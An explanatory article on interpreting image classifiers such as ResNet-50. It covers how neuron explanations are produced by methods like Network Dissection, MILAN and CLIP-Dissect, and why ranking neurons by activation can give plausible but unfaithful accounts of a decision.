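# Using neuron explanations and activation magnitudes to trace how an image classifier decides

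## Neurons, activations and class scores in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "fireboat" or "streetcar". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are learned by training on labelled pictures. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs numbers that depend on the picture. Many neurons output large numbers only when the picture contains something recognisable, such as snow or wheels. Researchers have devised methods for describing this feature in a word or phrase, called the neuron's explanation.

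Neuron explanations can be used in a simple way to guess why a network gave a picture its label. The method is to run the picture through the network, find the neurons that fired most strongly, and read their explanations as the features the network used. If the neurons for windows, water and cranes fired most strongly on a photograph labelled "fireboat", then presumably those features led to the label. This takes little work and anyone can read the result. Whether the result is correct depends on what happens between a neuron's firing and the label, which is easiest to see by following one photograph through the network.

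### From pixels to activation maps

ResNet-50 belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs from 1000 classes, including fireboats and streetcars. ResNet-50 is old and small by current standards, but research on neurons still relies on it.

The network receives the photograph as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of 147 weights (7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 colours deep). The network places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. The resulting sums form a grid of 112 by 112 numbers,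 called the filter's activation map, with high values where the image patch matches the filter's pattern.

Before the numbers go on to the next layer, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets every negative value to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produces a sum of about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 produces a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU changes to 0, as it would a sum of −0.1. An activation after ReLU therefore shows how strongly a pattern is present, but an activation of 0 doesn't show how far below zero the sum was.

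In a convolutional network (one built from sliding filters), "neuron" usually means a whole filter together with its map, also called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers instead use "channel" for the map and "neuron" for each position in it. The wider meaning suits neuron explanations better because a filter applies the same weights to every patch of the picture. A filter that responds to windows in the top left corner also responds to windows in the bottom right, so one explanation covers all positions.

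Deeper in ResNet-50 the maps become smaller and more numerous, until the last block produces 2048 maps of only 7 by 7 numbers. Each number also draws on a wider area of the photograph. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give the rule for the width $R_k$ of that area, in pixels, at layer $k$:

$$R_k = R_{k-1} + (f_k - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{k-1}$$

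Here $f_k$ is the width of the layer's filter, and each $s$ is the step by which an earlier layer moves its filter. In ResNet-50, a neuron's window is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the next layer and 19 after the first 3-by-3 filter. By the last block it is wider than the photograph. An early neuron's window is too small to contain more than an edge or a texture, while a late neuron can respond to a whole boat. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) shows this progression in InceptionV1, the network that won ImageNet's classification contest in 2014. Its early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, later layers to eyes, leaves and water, and layers near the end to features that almost match the classes.

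A vision transformer, the other common kind of image classifier, cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers, rather than using channels of this sort. The neurons that researchers explain are usually the hidden units of the small networks inside each layer. Each unit outputs one number per patch.

### From activation maps to a class

At the end of ResNet-50 each 7-by-7 map shrinks to a single number, the average of its 49 values. This step is called pooling, and it leaves 2048 numbers to stand for the entire photograph. The last layer turns them into 1000 class scores, or logits. The logit $z_c$ of a class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pooled activations $a_k$ plus a constant, the bias $b_c$:

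$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

The weight $w_{c,k}$ states how much one unit of activation in neuron $k$ adds to the score of class $c$, and it can be negative. Every neuron has 1000 such weights, one per class. A cut-down version with three neurons, two classes, no biases and invented numbers shows the arithmetic:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for "fireboat" | Weight for "streetcar" | Added to "fireboat" | Added to "streetcar" |
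|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| windows | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| water | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| crane | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| **Logit** | | | | **5.0** | **1.5** |

A final function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would leave them unchanged. The useful quantity for a decision is therefore the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a chosen rival. In the table, the margin of "fireboat" over "streetcar" is 3.5, which makes "fireboat" about 33 times as probable ($e^{3.5}$).

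The windows neuron fired hardest, so it would head the list of active features. It raised the fireboat score, but it raised the streetcar score by more. Without it the margin would have been 4.4, so the neuron made the decision less secure. These numbers are invented, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports a similar real case from a middle layer of InceptionV1. A cluster of window-like activations strongly supported "fireboat" and, taken on its own, supported "streetcar" even more strongly. That example is hand-picked, and its figures come from a linear approximation of the later layers.

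The same work summarizes its fireboat class as windows plus crane plus water, which looks just like the reading the procedure would produce. But the atlas, unlike a plain ranking by activation, fades out every activation that adds little to the fireboat score, so what remains visible has been selected for its effect on the output.

### Features and heat maps

Before researchers could list the features behind a classifier's decision, they usually showed the decision as a heat map, which colours the regions of the photograph that counted most towards a class. One early method, from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), uses the quantities above. It multiplies each of the last activation maps by its weight for the class, then adds the maps together position by position. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted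 the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat part below. The method locates objects well. In the 2014 ImageNet contest's localisation task, where a network must also draw a box around the object, it reached an error of 37.1% without training on any boxes. AlexNet, a 2012 network that did train on boxes, had reached 34.2%.

Apart from the bias, a logit is a sum over neurons and over positions in the image. Summing over only the neurons leaves one value per position, which gives a heat map, while summing over only the positions leaves one value per neuron, which can be used to make a list of features. A heat map of the fireboat may highlight the cabin without showing whether the neurons there detected windows, red paint or a railing. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the difference between where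 a network looks and what it is looking for.

A list of features provides information that a heat map lacks, but it omits location. A list of activations also omits the weights, which the heat map of Zhou and colleagues retains. Their map therefore changes when the class in question is "palace" instead of "dome", whereas a ranking by activation is the same for every class.

### What makes a neuron fire, and what its firing does

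Without the weights, the procedure runs two questions together. What makes this neuron fire? And what does its firing do to the output? Neuroscience has a name for each answer. The receptive field of a neuron is what it responds to, and its projective field is the effect it has on whatever comes after it. (Work on convolutional networks often uses both terms more narrowly. For Le and Borji the receptive field is the region of the previous layer that feeds a neuron, and the projective field is the set of neurons that receive its output.)

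Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't tell you how it affects the class scores. Similarly, you could test a motion sensor with people, cats and curtains and learn what sets it off without learning what it controls. You would have to follow its wire to find out whether it switches on a lamp, alerts a security firm, keeps something switched off or does nothing.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) coined the term "projective field" in *Network model of shape-from-shading* after running into this problem in a network they had trained to compute the curvature of simple surfaces from the shading in an image. The receptive fields of its units closely resembled those of neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers thought detected edges or bars, and that nobody had associated with shading. Anyone who had seen only the receptive fields would have called these units edge detectors and missed their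 role in computing curvature.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that most methods for interpreting networks study activations and so capture only the receptive field. They studied ResNet-50, among other networks, and point out that activations can't be negative after ReLU, but a neuron's effect on the output can be positive or negative. A highly active neuron may therefore be lowering the predicted class's score, and its activation alone doesn't show this.

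Neuron explanations mostly describe what makes a neuron fire, because the methods that write them start from pictures that activate it. The neuron's effect on the class scores is easier to measure in some layers than in others. In the last layer before the logits, its effect on each logit is its activation times a known weight. In earlier layers, the effect passes through later layers and depends on what other neurons are doing, so researchers have to estimate it or intervene on the neuron. Bau and colleagues ask whether a neuron that fires on trees is only correlated with them by chance or plays a causal part in how the network handles trees.

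### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on networks that process text, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without being the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

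An activation list can easily seem plausible. Neurons fire on things in the picture, so as long as their explanations are roughly accurate, the list will name things the reader can see, such as windows, water and a crane in a photograph of a fireboat. But suppose someone swapped the last layer's weights and biases for "fireboat" and "streetcar". The network would now label the photograph a streetcar, even though every activation before that layer, and therefore the list, would stay the same. The list therefore can't fully explain how either network labels the photograph.

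Asking people whether the list makes sense won't show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They are also wary of judging faithfulness by how useful an explanation is. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

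There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because researchers can't observe the decision process directly, and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

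## How a neuron is given a written explanation

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run thousands of pictures, called probe images, through the network. These needn't come from the network's training data. The images or image regions that activate the neuron most strongly are its top examples. If they all show airplanes, a person can write "airplanes" as the neuron's explanation.

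The last block of ResNet-50 alone has 2048 neurons, so researchers have been automating the work of explaining them since 2017. Their methods differ in where the words come from and how they measure whether a word fits a neuron.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, published the first automatic method. They merged several older datasets into one called Broden, which covers over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most of its photographs have labels for every pixel. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then takes four steps:

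1. Run the Broden photographs through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions of every concept, and explain the neuron by the concept that matches best.

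The measure of a match is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that the neuron and the label share by the area that at least one of them covers. If $M_k(x)$ is the region that neuron $k$ marks in photograph $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels in the whole dataset, 60 pixels have the label "tennis court", and 30 pixels are in both groups. The two groups together cover 130 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 30/130, or 0.23. A perfect match would have an IoU of 1. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

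In their 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues raised the share of marked positions to 1%. They also replaced the hand-labelled regions with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which object. This let them score each neuron against 1,825 concepts. They applied the method to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

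Bau and colleagues identified neuron 150 in that layer as an airplane detector. The training data had no "airplane" label, only scene classes such as "runway" and "hangar", whose photographs don't always contain an airplane. The neuron's IoU with airplanes was just 9.0%, but they also tested it as a detector on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. They classified a picture as containing an airplane if the neuron's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

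The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. For a high IoU, the neuron would have to cover the whole airplane and nothing else, while a detector only has to fire strongly somewhere on it. The threshold also limits the score. If a concept fills 5% of all positions, a neuron that marks 1% can't score above 0.2, even if everything it marks lies inside the concept. The neuron's map is also only 14 by 14, and the segmentation model makes mistakes (its mean IoU on objects was 23.4%). A low IoU is therefore weak evidence against an explanation.

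Passing the cut-off isn't strong evidence for an explanation either. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that only a small fraction of neurons pass it even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the 2017 study. Bau and colleagues had reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports their comparison of networks, but it doesn't show whether any one neuron's label is right.

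Network Dissection is also limited to the concepts in its dataset, Broden. In 2017 Bau and colleagues took the AlexNet neurons that people had been able to explain and asked raters whether the method's labels described each neuron's top examples. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden had too few suitable words for the colours and textures that neurons respond to. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. For one neuron, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk". Both may describe the top examples, but if the neuron also fires on window blinds, the activation list for a photo of a living room with blinds would wrongly include "crosswalk".

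### Formulas instead of single words

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the overlap score but allowed explanations that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the tennis-court example, suppose another 50 pixels have the label "baseball field" and the neuron marks 30 of them. The formula "tennis court OR baseball field" and the neuron then share 60 of the 150 pixels that either one covers, and the IoU rises from 0.23 to 0.40.

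There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each by one concept, scores the results and keeps the best ten again. They ran it on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. When they allowed up to ten concepts per formula, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, and longer formulas added little.

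A one-word label can miss much of what a neuron responds to. The best one-word label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports fields in general. With the one-word label, an activation list for a photograph of a tennis match could have "bullring" at the top.

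Some formulas need a person to interpret them. One neuron's explanation was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures show that all three have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search combined the labels of objects that have them. Other formulas joined unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

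### Free descriptions of the top examples

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a system that describes neurons in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask on each image showing where the neuron fired.

To teach MILAN what people say about such images, they showed the top examples of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks to three people each and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. They trained two models on the answers. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write the description $d$ for the top examples $E$. A small language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN chooses the description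 with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The subtracted term is there because people often write descriptions that are true but too general. One neuron in the paper fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. "Grass" would be a correct description of its top examples, and also of those of many other neurons. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores might look like this:

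| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | $-0.2 \log p(d)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | +0.92 | −2.99 |
| grass near animals | 0.01 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | +2.30 | **−2.30** |

People are twice as likely to write "grass" as "grass near animals" for these images. But they almost never write "grass near animals" about other neurons, so the subtracted term raises its score more, and it ends up with the higher score. At full weight ($\lambda = 1$), the same term would penalise common words such as "the" and produce broken sentences. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced its weight and applied the formula only to a shortlist of up to 50 descriptions to which the captioning model gives a high probability.

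Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with those of the human annotators using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks that they held out of training in turn, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the captioning model without the subtracted term between 0.27 and 0.34. They present this comparison mainly as a sanity check. There is reason to treat the scores with caution, because Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that giving every neuron the same description, "depictions", agreed with the annotators better than any real method did. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word matched their descriptions best.

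MILAN can misname things that were rare in its training data, as when it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Its descriptions are sometimes vague ("similar color patterns") or about the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. It omitted cupcakes when describing a neuron that fires on both dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect description of the top examples would capture only part of what the neuron responds to.

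### Matching words with an image-text model

MILAN needed 60,000 human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without any by using CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of images with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption are similar. CLIP-Dissect uses this to rate how well any word fits any image:

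1. Compute the similarity between every probe image and every word in a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Run the probe images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the neuron's activations.

The third step depends heavily on what counts as a match. Oikarinen and Weng first tried cosine similarity, which compares the two columns of numbers across all probe images. They tested it on the output neurons of ResNet-50, whose correct explanations are known because each neuron stands for one class. Cosine similarity found the right name for only 15.9% of these neurons when the vocabulary was the class names and the probe images were ImageNet's validation photographs. They attribute the low accuracy to the weight cosine similarity gives to images that hardly activate the neuron.

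Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 strongest images and found the right name for 95.0%. Its score for a word $t$ and a neuron $k$ is

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image $x$, and $p(x \in B_k)$ is the probability that the image is a true example of what the neuron detects. Oikarinen and Weng set this second probability by rank, from 0.998 for the strongest image down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and to zero for all others. An image with a probability of zero adds $\log 1 = 0$, so it doesn't affect the score. A word loses about 6.2 points ($\log 0.002$) for a complete mismatch with the strongest image, but only about 3.5 ($\log 0.03$) for a complete mismatch with the hundredth. A good word can therefore still score well when a few of the top images are odd. As in MILAN,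 the $\log p(t)$ term penalizes words that would suit any neuron.

CLIP-Dissect explained the neurons of five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours. CLIP-Dissect can also find concepts that the probe images don't contain. Using a probe set without birds, it correctly identified a neuron for little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP scored the bird's name as relatively close to those pictures. This is impressive for a neuron whose class is already known, but it also means that a word in an explanation may not describe anything in the neuron's top examples.

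The method also discards information about where in the image a neuron fired, because it averages each activation map. It works only on subjects that CLIP handles well, so Oikarinen and Weng don't expect it to work unaltered on, say, a classifier of astronomical images. And many neurons can't be described well by a single word. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons, the explanations were a good match for 65.5%.

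### Top examples that share more than one feature

All these methods look for words that fit the top examples, but those examples may have several things in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the neuron's top examples may show cats, and a method may well explain the neuron as "cat". A better captioning model won't solve this, because "cat" is a good caption for those pictures. Solving it requires other pictures, such as cats without cartons.

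Bouanani and colleagues look for these among the probe images. For each top example they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. They can then show both groups to a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) and ask what the first group has that the second lacks. They can also remove the shared content by arithmetic. If $\phi(x^+)$ is the embedding of a top example and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its weakly activating partner, both scaled to length 1, they compute

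$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much the two embeddings have in common, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that to subtract. The remainder should mostly represent the carton. The method adds up these remainders over the top examples, weighted by activation, and picks the word whose embedding is closest to the sum. But if CLIP's embeddings for "carton" and "cat" overlap, a high $\gamma$ also removes part of the carton, so the choice of $\gamma$ has to balance removing the cat against keeping the carton.

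An earlier method, FALCON (2023), also used weakly activating images, but it deleted any word that described both the weakly and strongly activating images, even if the word was partly right. According to Bouanani and colleagues, only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable.

Another way to separate the cat from the carton is to make new pictures. Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, does this as its last step:

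1. Add cropped versions of the strongest images to the probe set, so that small details can fill a picture of their own.
2. Have a captioning model describe each of the top examples, and have a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) summarise what the captions share in five candidate explanations.
3. Have an image generator draw ten pictures for each candidate, run them through the network, and choose mainly by which candidate's pictures rank highest in activation.

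If the candidates for the carton neuron are "cats" and "cardboard boxes", most of the generated cat images will not contain boxes, so the neuron should respond weakly to them. This step can only choose among the candidates, so if the captions never mention the boxes, no images will be generated to test that explanation.

People who saw ten top examples of each neuron rated Describe-and-Dissect's explanations for ResNet-50 at 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN. Describe-and-Dissect had selected those images itself, so the ratings measure how well its explanations fit its own evidence. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) got much poorer results from Describe-and-Dissect when they tested explanations on generated images. They blame its crops, which they say are hard to interpret and lead to broad explanations such as "various perched creatures".

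LINE uses the results of earlier tests to propose each new concept. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept based on the list, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is added to the list as the concept's score. The language model then proposes a more general concept that covers the top three, and the concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's explanation.

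The starting names for one neuron in ResNet-50 included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model used these to propose "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly than any of the starting names. The general concept proposed at the end, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, a quarter of LINE's final explanations came from the language model and weren't in the starting vocabulary, which suggests roughly how often a fixed list lacks a better word.

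LINE needs only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights. But it can't find a concept that its image generator can't draw, which is a serious limit for medical or satellite images. A poor starting list can also leave the search far from the right concept. If a neuron fires on several unrelated things, the search may keep improving its description of one and never reach the others.

Other recent systems give the language model more freedom. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MAIA (2024) as an agent that can look at top examples, generate new images and edit existing ones before it chooses an explanation. It could erase the carton from a photograph and check whether the activation drops. OpenMAIA (2025) does the same with open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that such agents are harder to follow than a fixed loop with a visible record of scores. DEXTER (2025)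 adjusts the text prompt of an image generator step by step until the resulting pictures activate the neuron as strongly as possible.

### Strong activations and unknown effects

Most of these methods, whether they use existing images or generate new ones, explain a neuron by what activates it most. CLIP-Dissect's 100 images are 0.2% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The poor result of cosine similarity gives a practical reason for this choice, but that test used output neurons, which training has tied to one class each. A neuron in an earlier layer may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another, and Oikarinen and Weng concede that their method and most others will miss the weaker response.

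According to *Beyond Top Activations*, Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and searches for a separate formula in each. Someone who sees a moderate activation can then look up the explanation for that band. With the other methods, they would get an explanation written for pictures that activated the neuron much more strongly.

None of these methods uses the weights that lead from the neuron to the output, so the explanations don't describe the neuron's effect on the class scores. Bouanani and colleagues call an explanation faithful when the neuron responds to what the explanation describes. This is a narrower claim than saying that the explanation reflects how the network reached its decision.

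An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows how little an explanation can reveal about this effect. They applied Describe-and-Dissect to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite photographs into ten kinds of land cover, with ImageNet and Broden pictures among the probe images. In the last block, it labelled 41.65% of the neurons "fishing". Removing all of them did not change the accuracy of any class, perhaps because these neurons hardly fire on satellite photographs. It labelled another 29.74% "pink" or "purple", and removing those cut the average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. None of these explanations has an obvious connection with land cover, so a reader could not have told from them which group the classifier depended on.

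## Listing the most active neurons for one image

Once every neuron in a layer has an explanation, making an activation list for a new photograph takes one run of the network and a sort:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Run the photograph through the network and record the activation map of every neuron in that layer.
3. Reduce each map to one number, usually its mean or its maximum.
4. Rescale the numbers if necessary, for example by subtracting each neuron's average over a dataset.
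5. Sort the neurons from the highest number to the lowest.
6. Keep the top few.
7. Look up the explanation of each neuron that remains.
8. Enlarge each of these neurons' maps to the size of the photograph and mark the places where it is high.

These steps are easy, but most of them involve a choice, so two people can get different lists from the same network and photograph.

### Which layer to list

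The layer determines what kind of feature can appear in the list, from edges and textures in the early layers to whole objects in the late ones. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, ranked neurons in a VGG-16 they had trained to detect whether a photograph contained people. They used only layers 3 to 9 because the image patches corresponding to neurons in the first two layers were too small to be useful, and those from layer 10 onwards covered most of the photograph.

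The last layer before the logits has the simplest connection with the class scores, but its explanations may do little more than repeat the class. *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) shows a ResNet-50 correctly classifying a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The top neuron on its list has the explanation "tench". A reader learns from this that the network has something like a tench detector, but not whether it responds to fins, scales or an angler's hands. To find that out, the reader would need a list from an earlier layer, where each neuron's effect on the class scores is harder to work out.

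### Mean, maximum or variance

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and two neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 respond to grass and to dog collars. Each has a map of 49 numbers. With invented activations, the choice of summary reverses their order:

| Neuron | Activation map | Mean | Maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 4.0 at 35 positions, 0 at 14 | **2.9** | 4.0 | 3.3 |
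| dog collar | 12.0 at 2 positions, 0 at 47 | 0.5 | **12.0** | **5.6** |

Ranking neurons by their mean activation favours features that cover a large area, while the maximum favours features that are strong somewhere, even if they are small. Lengerich and Konam's comparison also includes the variance of the activation map, which favours neurons that fire unevenly. A neuron that fires at the same strength everywhere has zero variance and drops to the bottom of the list, however strong it is.

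Using the mean makes sense in the last block of ResNet-50 because the network itself averages each map and passes only the averages on to the logits. This reason doesn't apply in earlier layers, where the next filters are applied to the maps position by position. Bouanani and colleagues use the mean for convolutional neurons in general. The maximum suits the question of whether an object is present at all, and Bau and colleagues used it when they tested their airplane neuron as a detector.

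How the explanation was produced also matters. If a method chose a neuron's top examples by mean activation, they will tend to be pictures in which the feature fills much of the frame. The explanation may not fit an image where the neuron's high maximum activation comes from one small spot.

### Activations have no common scale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls activations ["unitless numbers"]. Each neuron has its own scale, so an activation of 5.0 in one neuron and 4.0 in another doesn't mean the first neuron's feature is more strongly present.

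This follows from how ReLU works. Take any neuron, multiply its incoming weights and its bias by 10, and divide by 10 all the weights with which the next layer reads it. Multiplying a sum by 10 before ReLU multiplies the result by 10, so the two changes cancel:

$$w_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}\, x + b) = \frac{w_{\text{out}}}{10}\,\text{ReLU}(10\,w_{\text{in}}\, x + 10\,b)$$

The altered network gives every picture exactly the same class scores as before, but the neuron's activations are now ten times as high, and it may have moved from the bottom of the list to the top. Someone could rescale a whole layer in the same way, so a single list should never mix raw activations from different layers. Differences in scale may be milder within a layer, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that an activation of 3.0 means the same thing for two neurons.

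Neurons also differ in how often they fire. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. Of these, 29 had an activation above zero on more than half of 1,370 test images. If one of these 29 neurons fires on a new photograph, we learn little from that alone about how the photograph differs from others.

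Rescaling compares a neuron with its own usual behaviour. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on the photograph, and $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $m_k$ are its average, standard deviation and maximum over some dataset, common options are:

$$\text{excess} = a_k - \mu_k \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{a_k}{\mu_k} \qquad \text{standard score} = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} \qquad \text{share of maximum} = \frac{a_k}{m_k}$$

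Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 also multiplies their average, standard deviation and maximum by 10. The last three measures therefore stay the same, but the excess grows tenfold. Subtracting the average corrects for neurons that are always active, but it doesn't put different neurons on a common scale.

Dalal and Sarker used the share of maximum to decide which images activate a neuron, and set the threshold at half. A neuron whose highest activation is 12 therefore counts as active from 6 upwards. They needed this rule to write explanations, but it would work equally well for listing an image's most active neurons. Its weakness is that the maximum comes from a single image, so one unusual image can make a neuron look inactive on all the others.

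### Three lists for one fire engine

An invented example shows how much rescaling can matter. A network classifies a photograph as "fire engine", and its last layer before the logits has six neurons with the following activations:

| Neuron | Activation | Dataset average | Excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road surface | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| wheels | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| large windows | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
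| red painted metal | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| ladders | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| yellow surfaces | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Sorting by each of the three measures gives three different lists:

| Place | By activation | By excess | By ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road surface | wheels | ladders |
| 2 | wheels | large windows | wheels (tied) |
| 3 | large windows | red painted metal | red painted metal (tied) |
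| 4 | red painted metal | ladders | large windows |
| 5 | ladders | road surface | road surface |
| 6 | yellow surfaces | yellow surfaces | yellow surfaces |

Someone who reads only the top three neurons would get a different account of the decision from each ranking. The ranking by activation suggests a vehicle with large windows on a road, which could be a bus. The ranking by excess suggests that the vehicle is also red. The ranking by ratio gives ladders, wheels and red metal, which most people would recognise as a fire engine. Only the wheels appear in all three rankings' top three.

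The ratio gives the most convincing list, but the list may still be wrong. The ladder neuron comes first because it is usually almost inactive, so even a weak activation is unusual and helps show how this photograph differs from others. Whether it contributed more to the "fire engine" score than the wheels neuron depends on the weights, which none of the three measures includes.

The yellow neuron comes last every time because it didn't fire. The absence of yellow may still have helped the network tell the fire engine from a school bus, but a list of active neurons leaves out missing features. Sorting by the absolute value of the excess would move the yellow neuron up to fifth place, ahead of the road neuron.

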